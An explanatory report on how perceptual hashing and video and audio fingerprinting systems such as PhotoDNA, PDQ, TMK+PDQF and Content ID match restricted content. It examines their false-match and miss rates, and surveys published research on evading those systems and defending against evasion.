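An agent faces a harder problem than these retrieval tests pose. Araz and colleagues took every clip from a track in the database, so each search had a right answer. Most music an agent encounters will not be on a list of restricted works, so the agent must decide whether the closest entry is close enough to count as a match. A program that ranks versions well may still need a threshold so loose that it accepts unrelated songs.

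The distinction between a recording and a song also applies to AI-made music. An ordinary fingerprint may match generated music that reproduces part of a recording almost exactly, but only version matching has much chance of detecting an existing melody in a new arrangement. Araz and colleagues point out that recent studies of musical influence, and of whether generators copy existing music, use CLAP to measure similarity. CLAP's version score of 0.02 suggests that it could overlook a copied melody in a new arrangement. They tested CLAP on official releases and covers rather than generated songs, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI-made music.

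If someone uses AI to imitate the band's singer in a new song, the result shares no recording or composition with the band's work, so neither a fingerprint of the studio track nor a version match would connect the two. To detect the imitation, a system would have to recognize the singer's voice.

### Video as frames in time

Some video systems fingerprint only selected frames. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a review of automated content analysis, describes a version of PhotoDNA that hashes certain "key frames" of a video. Matching frames show that two videos share images, but a system must also compare when those frames occur to establish that the videos share a sequence.

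Facebook developed TMK+PDQF with academics from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia and released it alongside PDQ. It builds time into the fingerprint. As Dalins and colleagues explain, the program first converts a video to 15 frames a second. For each frame it computes PDQ's 256 wave strengths, but it keeps the numbers instead of reducing them to ones and zeros. It then averages the lists from all the frames, 9,000 of them for a ten-minute video, into a single one-kilobyte list.

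This plain average would be the same if the scenes came in a different order. The program therefore calculates further averages in which a frame's weight depends on when it appears. Let f(t) be the list of strengths for the frame at time t. For a wave that repeats every P seconds, two of these weighted averages are proportional to

C = Σₜ f(t) · cos(2πt/P)  and  S = Σₜ f(t) · sin(2πt/P).

If a copy starts a few seconds late, C and S change in a predictable way, so a program can find the delay at which the two videos match best. *LAMV* (Baraldi, Douze and colleagues, 2018), the research behind Facebook's system, describes this search. The complete fingerprint is 258 kilobytes, about 8,000 times the size of a PDQ hash.

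The comparison has two stages. The program first measures whether the plain averages a and b point in the same direction:

similarity = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² · √Σᵢ bᵢ²).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and the developers recommend a threshold of 0.7. Only videos that pass go on to the second stage, which compares the weighted averages using the same threshold. The short first stage saves a lot of work, but the system misses any copy that fails it.

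Dalins and colleagues tested a video-matching program on altered copies of 3,366 videos that Australian police had seized in ten child exploitation investigations. The program matched every copy with a changed file format or a lower bitrate, and most of those with text scrolling across the picture. It usually failed when a crop removed more than 20% of the picture, and the researchers advised against relying on it for crops larger than 10%.

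Cutting five seconds from the beginning did little harm to matching, except in short videos. Adding a five-second title screen did much more harm, and most of those copies fell below the threshold. Dalins and colleagues had expected the title to matter less in longer videos, but their results neither confirmed nor ruled this out. Many ordinary uploads begin with a title, so an agent could miss copies that nobody had tried to disguise. The test measured only missed copies, so it doesn't show how often the program matches unrelated videos.

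A short extract inside a longer video is also hard to match. If somebody puts 20 seconds of the concert into a ten-minute compilation, the other footage dominates the compilation's average. A system can compare shorter stretches instead, but then it has far more codes to search. *The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2023) warns that very large databases raise the risk of false positives, and that many uses require high precision.

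Fingerprints from different video systems are incompatible, just as PDQ and PhotoDNA hashes are. Chau explains in *Initial Results of the Tech Coalition Video Hash Interoperability Alpha Project* that a database cannot automatically translate one company's format into another's. Somebody with the original videos has to hash them again. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual abuse, arranged for NCMEC and the nonprofit Thorn to do this for Google's and Meta's formats. The project had hashed more than 784,000 known videos by the end of 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*.

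These differences make it hard to compare systems fairly. The Tech Coalition's *PHVSpec*, from Brian Levine's team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is a benchmark for doing so. It is designed to cover diverse scenarios, let outsiders repeat the tests and give developers feedback that helps them improve their systems. Meta, Microsoft, Thorn and Videntifier supported the work. The white paper compares several systems, but the coalition's public summary gives no scores or ranking, so developers can't use the summary to choose a system for an agent.

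### How Content ID works

Content ID is YouTube's matching system for rightsholders whose work other people constantly upload. YouTube describes the process in its copyright transparency report for the second half of 2022. An approved partner, such as a film studio or record label, supplies a reference file for each work, along with its title and ownership details. YouTube computes fingerprints from the files and scans uploaded videos for matching content.

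The partner decides in advance whether to block a matching video, leave it up and collect the advertising revenue, or leave it up and track its viewing figures. The choice can differ by country, so the same video may earn money for a label in one place and be unavailable in another. When a match is uncertain, the system queues the possible claim for manual review.

YouTube limits access because these claims are automatic, and a single bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. Applicants must show that they need the system, understand copyright and have the resources to run it. At the end of 2022, more than 9,000 partners had access. A small label that does not qualify can go through a service provider that manages rights for others.

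Most people get simpler tools. Anyone can request a copyright removal through a web form and ask YouTube to block further copies of the removed video. YouTube reports that this blocking stopped more than 4 million uploads in the second half of 2023. It is close to the kind of removal an agent would need to honor, because it also covers new copies of the work, but it operates only on YouTube.

A successful request also gives the claimant access to the Copyright Match Tool, as does membership in YouTube's program that pays creators. The tool finds possible copies and lets the claimant decide what to do about them. YouTube says the tool shows what percentage of a video is the claimant's material and whether only the sound matched. The woman in the festival photograph could not use this route if her objection were about privacy, because YouTube treats copyright requests about privacy issues as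 invalid.

YouTube lists cover performances among the uses its tools must handle, so its aims go beyond matching exact recordings. It also says that Content ID must not match altered copies so loosely that it catches works that are merely similar. Its reports don't give the fingerprint function or the threshold that would show how similar a work must be to match.

### What an agent can learn from outside

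YouTube's reports describe tools for rightsholders and uploaders, but no public service that would let an agent check whether a clip matches a reference file. An agent with access to its user's account might see matches to the user's own videos. That would help the user find copies of their work, but it would not identify restricted works that belong to other people.

Whether a video plays is poor evidence of a removal. A missing video may have been blocked by a record label or deleted by its uploader. A video that plays may still have matched a reference file, since rightsholders chose to earn money from over 90% of Content ID claims in the second half of 2022. Policies also differ by country, so an agent running on a server abroad may see a different result from its user.

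The agent could do some matching itself. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *adventures in perceptual hashing* (2017) describes Chromaprint, an open audio fingerprinting library that converts every input to the same sampling rate before computing a fingerprint. An agent could use Chromaprint to compare two audio files it already has, but to recognize the band's studio recording, it would need a copy or a fingerprint of that recording.

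## How often matches are wrong and copies are missed

An agent that has a fingerprint of a restricted photograph needs to know how far to trust a match. The figure usually given for PhotoDNA is no more than one mistake in 50 billion. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers voluntary scanning for CSAM by messaging and email services, repeats this figure and describes it as an estimate based on testing.

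### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

The Commission cites one source, congressional testimony by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) said PhotoDNA had an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion" but mentioned no test. He used the figure to contrast PhotoDNA with a Facebook classifier that could tell broccoli from marijuana only 91% of the time.

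The one-in-50-billion figure predates the testimony. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. The technology had to analyze a picture in under two milliseconds, recognize at least 99% of the prohibited pictures and misclassify at most one image in 50 billion. Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, put these requirements to Farid, who agreed that they were "set up to fail" as a test for software that had to judge unfamiliar pictures. Farid then said that PhotoDNA, which only has to recognize known pictures, was distinct to about one in 50 billion.

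The same number was therefore given first as a target and later as a result, so the result may just be the target repeated. Someone may have measured it in between, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel know of no scientific evidence for it.

ICMEC, an international child-protection organization, has put the likelihood of a false positive at 1 in 10 billion. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* mentions an NCMEC study that claimed a false-positive rate below 1 in a trillion, with less than 2% of known pictures missed. The paper advises caution about that claim because little detail is available, and notes that most evaluations of PhotoDNA came from its users, who did not publish them. The two false-positive figures differ by a factor of 100, and it is unclear whether they count errors per picture or per comparison.

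### Errors per pair, per picture and per account

Suppose two unrelated pictures match with probability p. A system that checks one picture against a list of D entries makes D comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an unlisted picture matches at least one entry is

1 − (1 − p)^D ≈ pD,

where the approximation holds as long as pD is small. If p is 1 in 50 billion, the chance is 1 in 625,000 for a list of 80,000 entries, roughly the size of the database that Fairbrother and Farid discussed in 2021. For a list of a million entries it is 1 in 50,000. The rate per picture gets worse as the list grows, even though the hash function stays the same.

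The 2008 requirement concerned misclassified images, which suggests a rate per picture. Such a rate would be hard to test, because a tester would have to check about 150 billion unlisted pictures without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 50 billion. A rate per pair is much easier to test, because comparing 550,000 pictures with one another makes about 150 billion pairs. If the figure comes from testing, it is probably a rate per pair.

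The rates for a single system can differ widely, as Apple's abandoned plan shows. According to the news report *Apple to tune CSAM system to keep one-in-a-trillion false positive deactivation threshold*, Apple checked 100 million pictures that were not CSAM and found three false matches, or about 1 in 33 million. For planning, it assumed a worst case of 1 in a million, then required enough matches per account to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below 1 in a trillion. These rates are consistent with one another, but only the 1 in 33 million rate was measured.

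The share of declared matches that are wrong is 100% minus the precision. It depends on how many of the checked pictures are really on the list. If few are, most declared matches can be wrong even when the system has a tiny error rate per picture. Official documents sometimes confuse these rates. The European Commission writes that a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both numbers can be true only if prohibited pictures make up a particular share of the total, which would be about 9% if the classifier caught nearly all of them.

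### A test on celebrity faces

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA and NeuralHash on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They identified at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates in the collection. They then looked for different photographs whose hashes matched, which they call illegitimate collisions, and for near-duplicates whose hashes did not match.

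| | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | NeuralHash, identical codes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False collisions | 1 | 32 | 12 |
| Near-duplicates missed | 24.1% | 17.8% | 64.7% |

The thresholds are L2 distances taken from earlier studies, not from Microsoft. Those studies reported that thresholds in this range produced no false matches and found more than 99% of true copies. One saw no false match below a distance of 200, but in the new test the first false match appeared at 144. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran PhotoDNA from leaked code, but after discussions with Microsoft they say their results are accurate for the version in use. Apple reproduced all their NeuralHash results.

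The researchers also hashed the same number of pictures without people and found no false collisions with either function. A collection of this size contains about 20 billion pairs, so finding no errors is compatible with any true rate below roughly 1 in 7 billion and can't confirm a rate of 1 in 50 billion.

Portraits already tend to have similar hashes, and blurring makes them more alike. When the researchers heavily blurred the celebrity photographs, false NeuralHash collisions rose from 12 to 270, and in two cases five different photographs shared one hash. When they blurred only the faces, false collisions fell to 6, but the share of near-duplicates that NeuralHash missed rose to 77.3%. The researchers tested blurring because people who share CSAM may blur faces to hide an abuser's identity. Newspapers also blur bystanders, so an agent could meet the same problem in ordinary news photographs.

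The miss rate for true copies could be lower than the paper's figures, which combine several kinds of near-duplicate. These included identical pictures, pictures with a different color filter, and separate photographs in which the person held nearly the same pose. The second frame on site F might have counted as one of these separate photographs. An agent whose instructions cover only the original photograph would be right not to match it, but this test would record a miss. The NeuralHash miss rate of 64.7% also doesn't quite match the paper's own counts, 1,559 found out of 4,629, which give 66.3%.

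NeuralHash's miss rate is high partly because the researchers counted only identical codes as matches. Accepting close codes too would have caught more copies but produced more false matches.

The researchers had no CSAM to test on. They had asked organizations that hold it for help but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. They acknowledge that error rates on real CSAM may be somewhat lower, and that CelebA, the collection they used, is narrow because most of the faces look straight at the camera and more than 70% are white. A test on portraits is more relevant to an agent trying to recognize festival portraits than to a CSAM scanner, though festival pictures would have more varied backgrounds and poses.

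### From collisions to a rate per pair

To estimate what would happen in larger collections, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated each function's *effective length*, the number of independent, evenly balanced bits that would produce as many false matches as they observed. PhotoDNA's full code has 1,152 bits, but its effective length on faces was 34.2 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29.2 bits at 175.

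Part of that drop comes from accepting inexact matches. Even a perfectly random 256-bit code would have an effective length of only about 123 bits if matches could differ by up to 31 bits. The rest of the drop comes from similarities between the hashes of different faces.

An effective length of n bits means that one pair in 2ⁿ matches by accident:

2^34.2 ≈ 20 billion  and  2^29.2 ≈ 600 million.

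These rates are nearly the raw counts of false collisions divided by the number of pairs. After removing the near-duplicates, the researchers had 197,970 photographs, which make about 19.6 billion pairs. The first rate is one false collision in 19.6 billion pairs, and the second is 32.

They conclude that the real error rate is many orders of magnitude above 1 in 50 billion, but whether that follows depends on the unit. Their percentages are rates per picture, giving the share of pictures in a collection that falsely match at least one other. By that measure, PhotoDNA misses the 2008 target by a wide margin. At a threshold of 150, they estimate that 0.005% of pictures would falsely match something in a collection of a million, and 0.51% in a collection of 100 million. At 175, the shares are 0.16% and 16.1%.

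If the old claim was about pairs, the gap at a threshold of 150 is much smaller. The observed rate, 1 in 20 billion, is only two and a half times the claimed 1 in 50 billion, and one collision is too few to tell the two rates apart. If the pairs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 780 billion to 1 in 3.5 billion. At a threshold of 175, the observed rate is about 80 times the claimed one, and 32 collisions are too many to be explained by chance.

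### Copies that ordinary edits hide

The celebrity test used pictures that already resembled one another. In an earlier evaluation, *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) altered pictures deliberately, which shows more clearly which edits cause misses. They made seven simple changes to each of 250,000 Flickr photographs and compared the results with the originals. They did not test PhotoDNA because it was not readily available.

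The table converts their average distances into bits. The last column gives the share of copies whose NeuralHash code was identical to the original's.

| Change | PDQ bits that differ, of 256 | NeuralHash bits that differ, of 96 | Identical NeuralHash codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged by half | 6 | 0.3 | 73.6% |
| Heavily compressed | 2 | 0.8 | 49.2% |
| Reduced to a small thumbnail | 18 | 8 | 1.0% |
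| Watermark added in a corner | 26 | 5 | 3.7% |
| Cropped by 5% on every side | 83 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Black border added | 101 | 7 | 0.4% |
| Mirrored | 127 | 27 | 0.1% |

With PDQ's usual limit of 31 bits, an agent would find nearly all the compressed and enlarged copies. The average watermarked copy also falls within the limit, but the distances vary so much that the agent would miss many of them. Cropping 5% from every side leaves 81% of the picture but moves the average copy far outside the limit, so the agent would probably miss the much tighter crop on site D.

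Most of these edits changed only a few bits of an image's NeuralHash code, but the code rarely stayed identical. Even after compression, fewer than half of the codes were unchanged. This helps explain why exact matching missed so many celebrity near-duplicates. A test that also accepted close codes would probably have missed fewer.

McKeown and Buchanan also looked for accidental matches, using about 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr pictures. PDQ did particularly well, with an average distance of 128 bits and a spread only slightly wider than coin tosses would give. The closest pair was 10 bits apart, but those two may have been versions of one picture, because the researchers had removed only files that were identical byte for byte. Fifty million pairs are also too few to reveal an error that happens once in billions. Even if there were no errors, the test could rule out only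 rates above about 1 in 17 million.

When they put the same black border around unrelated pictures, most of the hash functions produced more similar hashes for them. The average pHash distance fell from about 31 bits to 27, out of 64. Screenshots from one app often share the same bars and buttons, which might have a similar effect. If so, the frame around the picture on site E could both keep it from matching the original and bring its hash closer to those of unrelated screenshots.

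### An agent with 10,000 portraits

Suppose an agent checks 10,000 portraits, none of them restricted, against an imaginary list of a million restricted portraits. It makes 10 billion comparisons. At the per-pair rates from the celebrity test, the expected number of false matches is

10¹⁰ / 2^34.2 ≈ 0.5 at a threshold of 150, and
10¹⁰ / 2^29.2 ≈ 16 at a threshold of 175.

Whether half a false match per 10,000 portraits is tolerable depends on how many true matches there are. Suppose that 1 portrait in 100,000 is a copy of something on the list. A million portraits would then contain ten copies on average and produce about 50 false matches.

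| For a million portraits | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed portraits | 10 | 10 |
| Copies found | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| False matches | 51 | 1,620 |
| Precision | 13% | 0.5% |

At the stricter threshold, about one match in eight would be correct. At the looser one, the agent would find slightly more of the listed portraits, but only about one match in 200 would be correct.

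The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The portraits and the list entries are about as alike as the celebrity photographs.
- The comparisons are independent of one another.
- The agent has PhotoDNA and uses the researchers' thresholds, which may not be Microsoft's.
- The agent misses the same share of copies as the test missed near-duplicates.
- One portrait in 100,000 is listed. This number is invented for the example.

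The last assumption matters a great deal. If b is the share of pictures that are really listed and r is the recall, then

precision ≈ br / (br + pD).

Half the matches are right when br equals pD. At a threshold of 150, that happens when about 1 portrait in 15,000 is listed, and at 175, when about 1 in 500 is. An agent browsing a site where people repost deleted pictures could easily see listed portraits more often than either rate, while one searching a professional stock library would probably see them far less often than either.

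The result for the stricter threshold is also uncertain because it rests on a single observed collision. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 280 false matches per million portraits, so precision could be anywhere from 85% down to 3%. The estimate for the looser threshold is much more certain because it rests on 32 collisions, and precision stays below 1% throughout its interval.

If the actual rate is instead exactly 1 in 50 billion pairs, a million portraits would produce 20 false matches and 7.6 true ones, so most matches would still be wrong. If the rate is 1 in 50 billion pictures, the agent could check a million portraits a day for a decade and probably never see a false match.

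### What platforms report

Listed material can be even rarer than the example assumes. According to the European Commission, Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items of content in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or about 1 in 370,000.

Judging by these numbers, the celebrity test also seems to overstate errors in ordinary use. At 1 false match in 20 billion pairs, a list of a million entries would have produced about 490,000 false matches among Microsoft's 9.6 billion items, nearly 20 times the number it identified as CSAM. Reviewers could have rejected that many, but it is simpler to suppose that most of the items were probably not portraits, the list may have been shorter, and Microsoft may use a stricter threshold. LinkedIn's figures support the same conclusion. It checked more than 46 million images over two years and identified three. Neither company's figures include how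 many matches reviewers rejected.

Google's hash matching flagged 1,576 items in 2023, and reviewers did not confirm 18 of them (1.14%). In 2024, they did not confirm 10 out of 1,834 (0.54%). Counting the unconfirmed items as errors gives a precision of about 99%, far better than in the portrait example. Some of the matches may have been byte-for-byte copies, which a cryptographic hash finds with practically no risk of an accidental match. An unconfirmed item isn't necessarily a false match, since the system may have correctly recognized a picture that should never have been on the list.

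Meta's published error rate is lower than Google's, but Meta counts errors differently. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) reports that matching technology led the company to act on about 1.5 million pictures and videos in 2024. These came from private messages on Messenger and Instagram involving at least one user in the European Union. Users appealed about 76,900 of those decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800. Meta divides the reversals by the 1.5 million pictures and videos to get an "overturn rate" of 0.12%.

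The 0.12% figure is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out every error that nobody appealed. Users appealed only about 5% of the decisions, and Meta reversed 2.3% of those. The true error rate could be lower than 2.3%, because people who know they have done nothing wrong may be more likely to appeal. But some of them will not bother, or will not understand what happened. The figure was 0.32% in 2023, and Meta's report doesn't explain the fall.

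Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel treat the 0.12% as consistent with their own estimates for PhotoDNA. The figures aren't comparable, because Meta's is a share of the items it acted on, while theirs is a share of all the pictures checked. A service could be wrong about 0.12% of the items it acts on but only a tiny share of the pictures it checks. Meta also doesn't name the matching technology behind its figure.

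Meta's rate would not carry over to an agent, because it depends on one service's mix of messages, lists and settings, none of which an agent would share. The Commission warns that even the platforms' figures are hard to compare, because each company chose its own method. Disputes over copyright claims are an even poorer guide, because many are about whether the use was permitted rather than whether the match was correct.

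### How review and repeated matches reduce errors

All five companies that reported to the European Commission said that people check at least some of their hash matches. At Meta, reviewers audit a daily sample and get an alert when one group of matching items grows unusually large. The alert is useful because if a popular harmless picture falsely matches a list entry, every user who shares it triggers the same error, and a reviewer who spots it can correct every instance.

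Review can greatly raise precision. Suppose reviewers in the portrait example recognize every true match and wrongly accept 1% of the false ones. At a threshold of 150, they would look at about 59 matches per million portraits, and precision would rise from 13% to about 94%. At 175, they would look at more than 1,600 matches per million, and precision would reach only about 34%, because the false matches they accepted would still outnumber the true ones. Reviewers also can't catch copies that the system missed, because they see only the matches.

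The 1% is another invented figure, and it might be optimistic for portraits. Someone who reviews CSAM can usually judge a flagged picture by itself, since a picture of a hamburger, for example, is clearly a wrong match. But a portrait of a woman at a festival looks the same whether or not she asked for its removal. To confirm the match, the reviewer would need to see the original, which a list of fingerprints doesn't include.

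Delays in correcting a false match also do harm. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that while an appeal is pending, a platform may suspend an innocent person's account and has to store the wrongly flagged pictures. An agent that mistakenly left a picture out of a slide show would do much less harm than a platform that mistakenly reported someone to the police, so the agent might reasonably accept lower precision.

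A system can also wait for several matches before it acts, as Apple planned to do with its threshold of about 30. Suppose an agent examines an album of 100 unlisted portraits, again with a list of a million entries. If the errors are independent, the chances of false matches are:

| False matches in the album | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.5% | 15% |
| At least two | 0.001% | 1.2% |

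Requiring a second match cuts the risk about 400-fold at the stricter threshold and about 13-fold at the looser one. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because errors in an album are not independent. A photographer often takes ten nearly identical shots of the same person, and if one of them falsely matches an entry, the other nine may well match it too. Apple's figure of 1 in a trillion accounts is doubtful for the same reason if Apple assumed independent errors when calculating it.

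The rule works best against people who keep many listed pictures. In Fairbrother's interview, Farid explained that people who trade CSAM tend to hold hundreds or thousands of images. A system that misses a quarter of listed pictures would still find about 75 out of 100, far more than Apple's threshold required. But the woman at the festival asked for the removal of one photograph. A site that reposts it will usually have only one copy, so an agent that waited for a second match would never act on her request.

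## Deliberate evasion and manufactured matches

Most of the misses and false matches described so far were accidents, but some people cause them on purpose. A harasser who wants the festival photograph to stay online can alter it until it no longer matches its list entry, which researchers call *evasion*. Someone who wants a harmless picture or video to disappear can try to make it match a restricted work, which is called a *forced match*.

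People have more reason to evade detection as more services check uploads. According to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*, platforms should have had measures to detect illegal intimate images in place by 30 September 2026. Someone whose upload is blocked on several platforms has a reason to alter the picture, and an agent may later come across the altered copy.

### How easily an attacker can avoid a match

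Researchers disagree about this, partly because some assume a *white-box* attacker, who knows how the matching system works, and others assume a *black-box* attacker, who can only submit pictures and observe the results.

Madden and colleagues tested black-box attacks on PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). They used 100 pictures, limited the number of tries and required each altered picture to stay close to the original. Every attempt to force a match failed. The most successful evasion attack on each function worked for 92% of pictures with PhotoDNA, 28% with NeuralHash and 1% with PDQ. Madden and colleagues concluded that all three functions were notably robust, but the 92% evasion rate makes that hard to accept for PhotoDNA.

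The 1% for PDQ may also be too low. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion only if at least 30% of the bits changed, which is 77 of PDQ's 256. A system with PDQ's usual limit of 31 bits would lose the match once 32 bits changed.

A thesis from Imperial College London, *Perceptual hashing-based client-side scanning*, reached the opposite conclusion about black-box attackers. In its large-scale test, more than 99.9% of the altered pictures escaped detection while keeping their content. Madden and colleagues object that earlier studies of this kind neglected realistic limits on distortion and the number of tries, and that without such limits an attack may always succeed. How much this objection matters depends on the attacker. A platform can notice someone who uploads thousands of variants of one picture, but nobody would notice that person testing them at home on a copy of the software. A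 harasser might also accept a copy that looks somewhat worse.

Researchers disagree less about white-box attackers. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) conclude in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* that attackers who know PhotoDNA's design can evade it and force matches, and that it is unreliable for detecting illicit content. This is compatible with the 2024 results, because Madden and colleagues deliberately excluded such attackers.

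In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the same eight systems against both kinds of attacker. Before they added any defense, white-box attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on average and black-box attacks 20.6%.

These are all tests of matching functions, and a working platform has other protections. In 2022 Ofcom noted a lack of evidence that attacks shown in research would scale to real systems.

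### Secrecy as protection

If knowing the design helps attackers this much, hiding it is an obvious precaution. Microsoft makes PhotoDNA's users sign non-disclosure agreements. Apple changed NeuralHash after outsiders released the first version's network, and kept the new details confidential. Ofcom explains that many published attacks need a copy of the hash function, or at least one hash or picture from the list, so restricting access to the function and the list can block those attacks.

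The matching function is easier to keep secret on a server, where the operator can watch for suspicious patterns of queries and respond. Once the matcher is part of a program on people's own devices, an attacker can take the program apart and recover some of the function or the list. PhotoDNA's code leaked despite Microsoft's agreements. An agent with a built-in matcher might run on millions of computers, and its developer would have to assume that attackers had the code.

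The developer could instead keep the matcher on a server, but then the agent couldn't compute hashes itself and would have to send the server every picture it wanted to check, exposing what the user is looking at. Using a server also doesn't hide the results. If an agent leaves one version of a photograph out of a slide show and includes another, its user can infer which version matched. Ofcom warns that an attacker who can observe a function's inputs and outputs may be able to work out its settings, especially if the attacker chooses the inputs.

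Keeping the list secret but not the hash function gives only partial protection. Apple planned to put NeuralHash on every iPhone but encrypt the list, so that attackers wouldn't know which hashes to imitate. Educated Guesswork points out that anyone who knows the function and has a picture on the list can compute its hash. The harasser at the festival could do this, because he has the photograph and can guess that the woman has reported it.

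Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults. Ofcom calls this a conundrum, because public scrutiny could reduce accidental errors and make people more willing to accept matching. Scrutiny could also reveal abuse. The Imperial thesis showed that whoever supplies a hash function can hide a second purpose in it, such as recognizing a particular person's face. Apple partly addressed this by giving up some secrecy to gain trust. It built the matcher into an operating system that was the same for all users, where security researchers could inspect it.

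### A defense that assumes the attacker knows everything

DualShield, the system Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, doesn't depend on a secret design. The white-box attackers in its tests knew the hash function, the threshold and the defense itself. The only thing they couldn't know was the random noise the system generates for each comparison.

The first of its two parts, *smoothing*, is used when the system compares a new picture with a listed one. The system adds slight random noise to both pictures, hashes them and compares the results. It repeats this many times and accepts the majority result. If an attacker finds a version of a picture that falls just outside the threshold, a little noise will often push it back inside.

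The second part, *hardening*, happens before the owner publishes the picture. A program makes small changes to the picture so that later copies will match it more securely and unrelated pictures will not match it. The owner publishes only the hardened version, so an attacker has to start from that.

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained new hash functions with provable guarantees against both evasion and forced matches. They describe their system as the first with such guarantees. A service that adopted it would need to compute new hashes from the original pictures for everything on its list, and many lists no longer have those pictures.

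Sun and colleagues tested DualShield on eight neural systems, including NeuralHash and CertPHash's C-PDNA and C-PDQ. The last two are neural counterparts of PhotoDNA and PDQ, so the results don't apply to the versions that platforms use. The attacks used 100 pictures from each of three collections, one of them AI-generated. The table lists white-box results averaged over three attack sizes, followed by two possible side effects.

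| System | Evasion succeeds, without DualShield | Evasion succeeds, with DualShield | Mildly edited copies missed, without | Mildly edited copies missed, with | Unrelated pairs that match, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOHash | 100% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| HybridHash | 100% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| SSCD | 100% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
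| SimDINO | 100% | 43.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| ViT2Hash | 100% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| C-PDNA | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| C-PDQ | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Smoothing alone cut the average success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 43.8%, and adding hardening cut it to 11.8%. Black-box success fell from 20.6% to 1.3%, nearly all of it because of hardening. The defense worked best against small alterations. White-box attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time with the smallest alterations and 30.8% with the largest, which also damaged the picture much more.

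The last two rows of the table, C-PDQ and C-PDNA, make the average white-box success rate under DualShield look better than it should. C-PDQ matched every pair of unrelated pictures, with or without DualShield, so its 0% evasion rate doesn't make it a useful matcher. C-PDNA matched 5.7% of unrelated pairs, so almost any picture would match something on a list of only 100 entries. Without them, the average is about 16%.

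*RD-PHash*, by Jiang, Sun and colleagues, reports a finding that may explain C-PDQ's behavior. In CertPHash's version of PDQ, many bits take the same value for most pictures, so each bit carries at most half the information it could. If this bias is spread evenly over the bits, the codes of two unrelated pictures differ at only 16% to 20% of positions, which is within the 20% that the DualShield tests accepted. Jiang and colleagues propose their own change to PDQ. With it, an attacker could alter up to 71% fewer bits, and the code kept almost all its information. The changed version produces different codes from ordinary PDQ, so it too would need new lists.

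Each zero in the last column comes from 2,000 pairs, too few to rule out a false match rate of about one in 700. At that rate, checking one picture against a million entries would produce more than 1,000 false matches.

DualShield also made most of the systems worse at recognizing ordinary copies. SSCD went from missing almost no mildly edited copies to missing nearly a quarter of them. An agent that mostly encounters recompressed and cropped pictures could lose more matches by using this defense than it gains.

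### What the guarantee covers

A low success rate in a test says little about attacks that nobody has tried yet. DualShield therefore also calculates a radius R for each match. No change to the new picture smaller than R can turn the match into a non-match, whatever method the attacker uses. The formula is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of how often the noisy comparisons agree, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a distance on the bell curve. Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.10 and 5,000 comparisons. If all 5,000 agree, p is 0.9986 and R is 0.10 × 2.993, or about 0.299.

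Seven of the eight systems had an average radius of 0.2993, and NeuralHash had 0.2987. The test had therefore reached its ceiling and can't show which system is most secure. C-PDQ had the same guarantee even though it couldn't distinguish unrelated pictures.

The guaranteed radius is also small. If R uses the same scale as the attacks, someone could change about 5,800 of a test picture's 786,432 color values by one brightness step out of 255 before the guarantee stopped applying. Even the smallest attacks in the test were more than 130 times larger. The guarantee doesn't cover crops, rotations or other edits that rearrange a picture.

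### Where an agent could use it

DualShield adds noise to both the listed picture and the new one, so the published method requires a copy of the listed picture. StopNCII and similar services keep only hashes, so an agent checking their lists could not use DualShield as described.

Hardening also has to be done before a picture circulates. The festival photographer could have hardened the woman's portrait before putting it online, but can't harden the copies already in circulation. A person whose private picture leaks never had a reason to harden it. Even a photographer who plans ahead might dislike the result. On a scale where 1 means identical, the hardened pictures scored 0.99 for similarity to the originals with C-PDQ but only 0.70 with DINOHash, which visibly changed their texture.

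Speed is another obstacle, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Their system made 100 noisy comparisons to decide whether two pictures matched, and then 5,000 for the guarantee. Even without the guarantee, checking one picture against a million entries would take 100 million comparisons.

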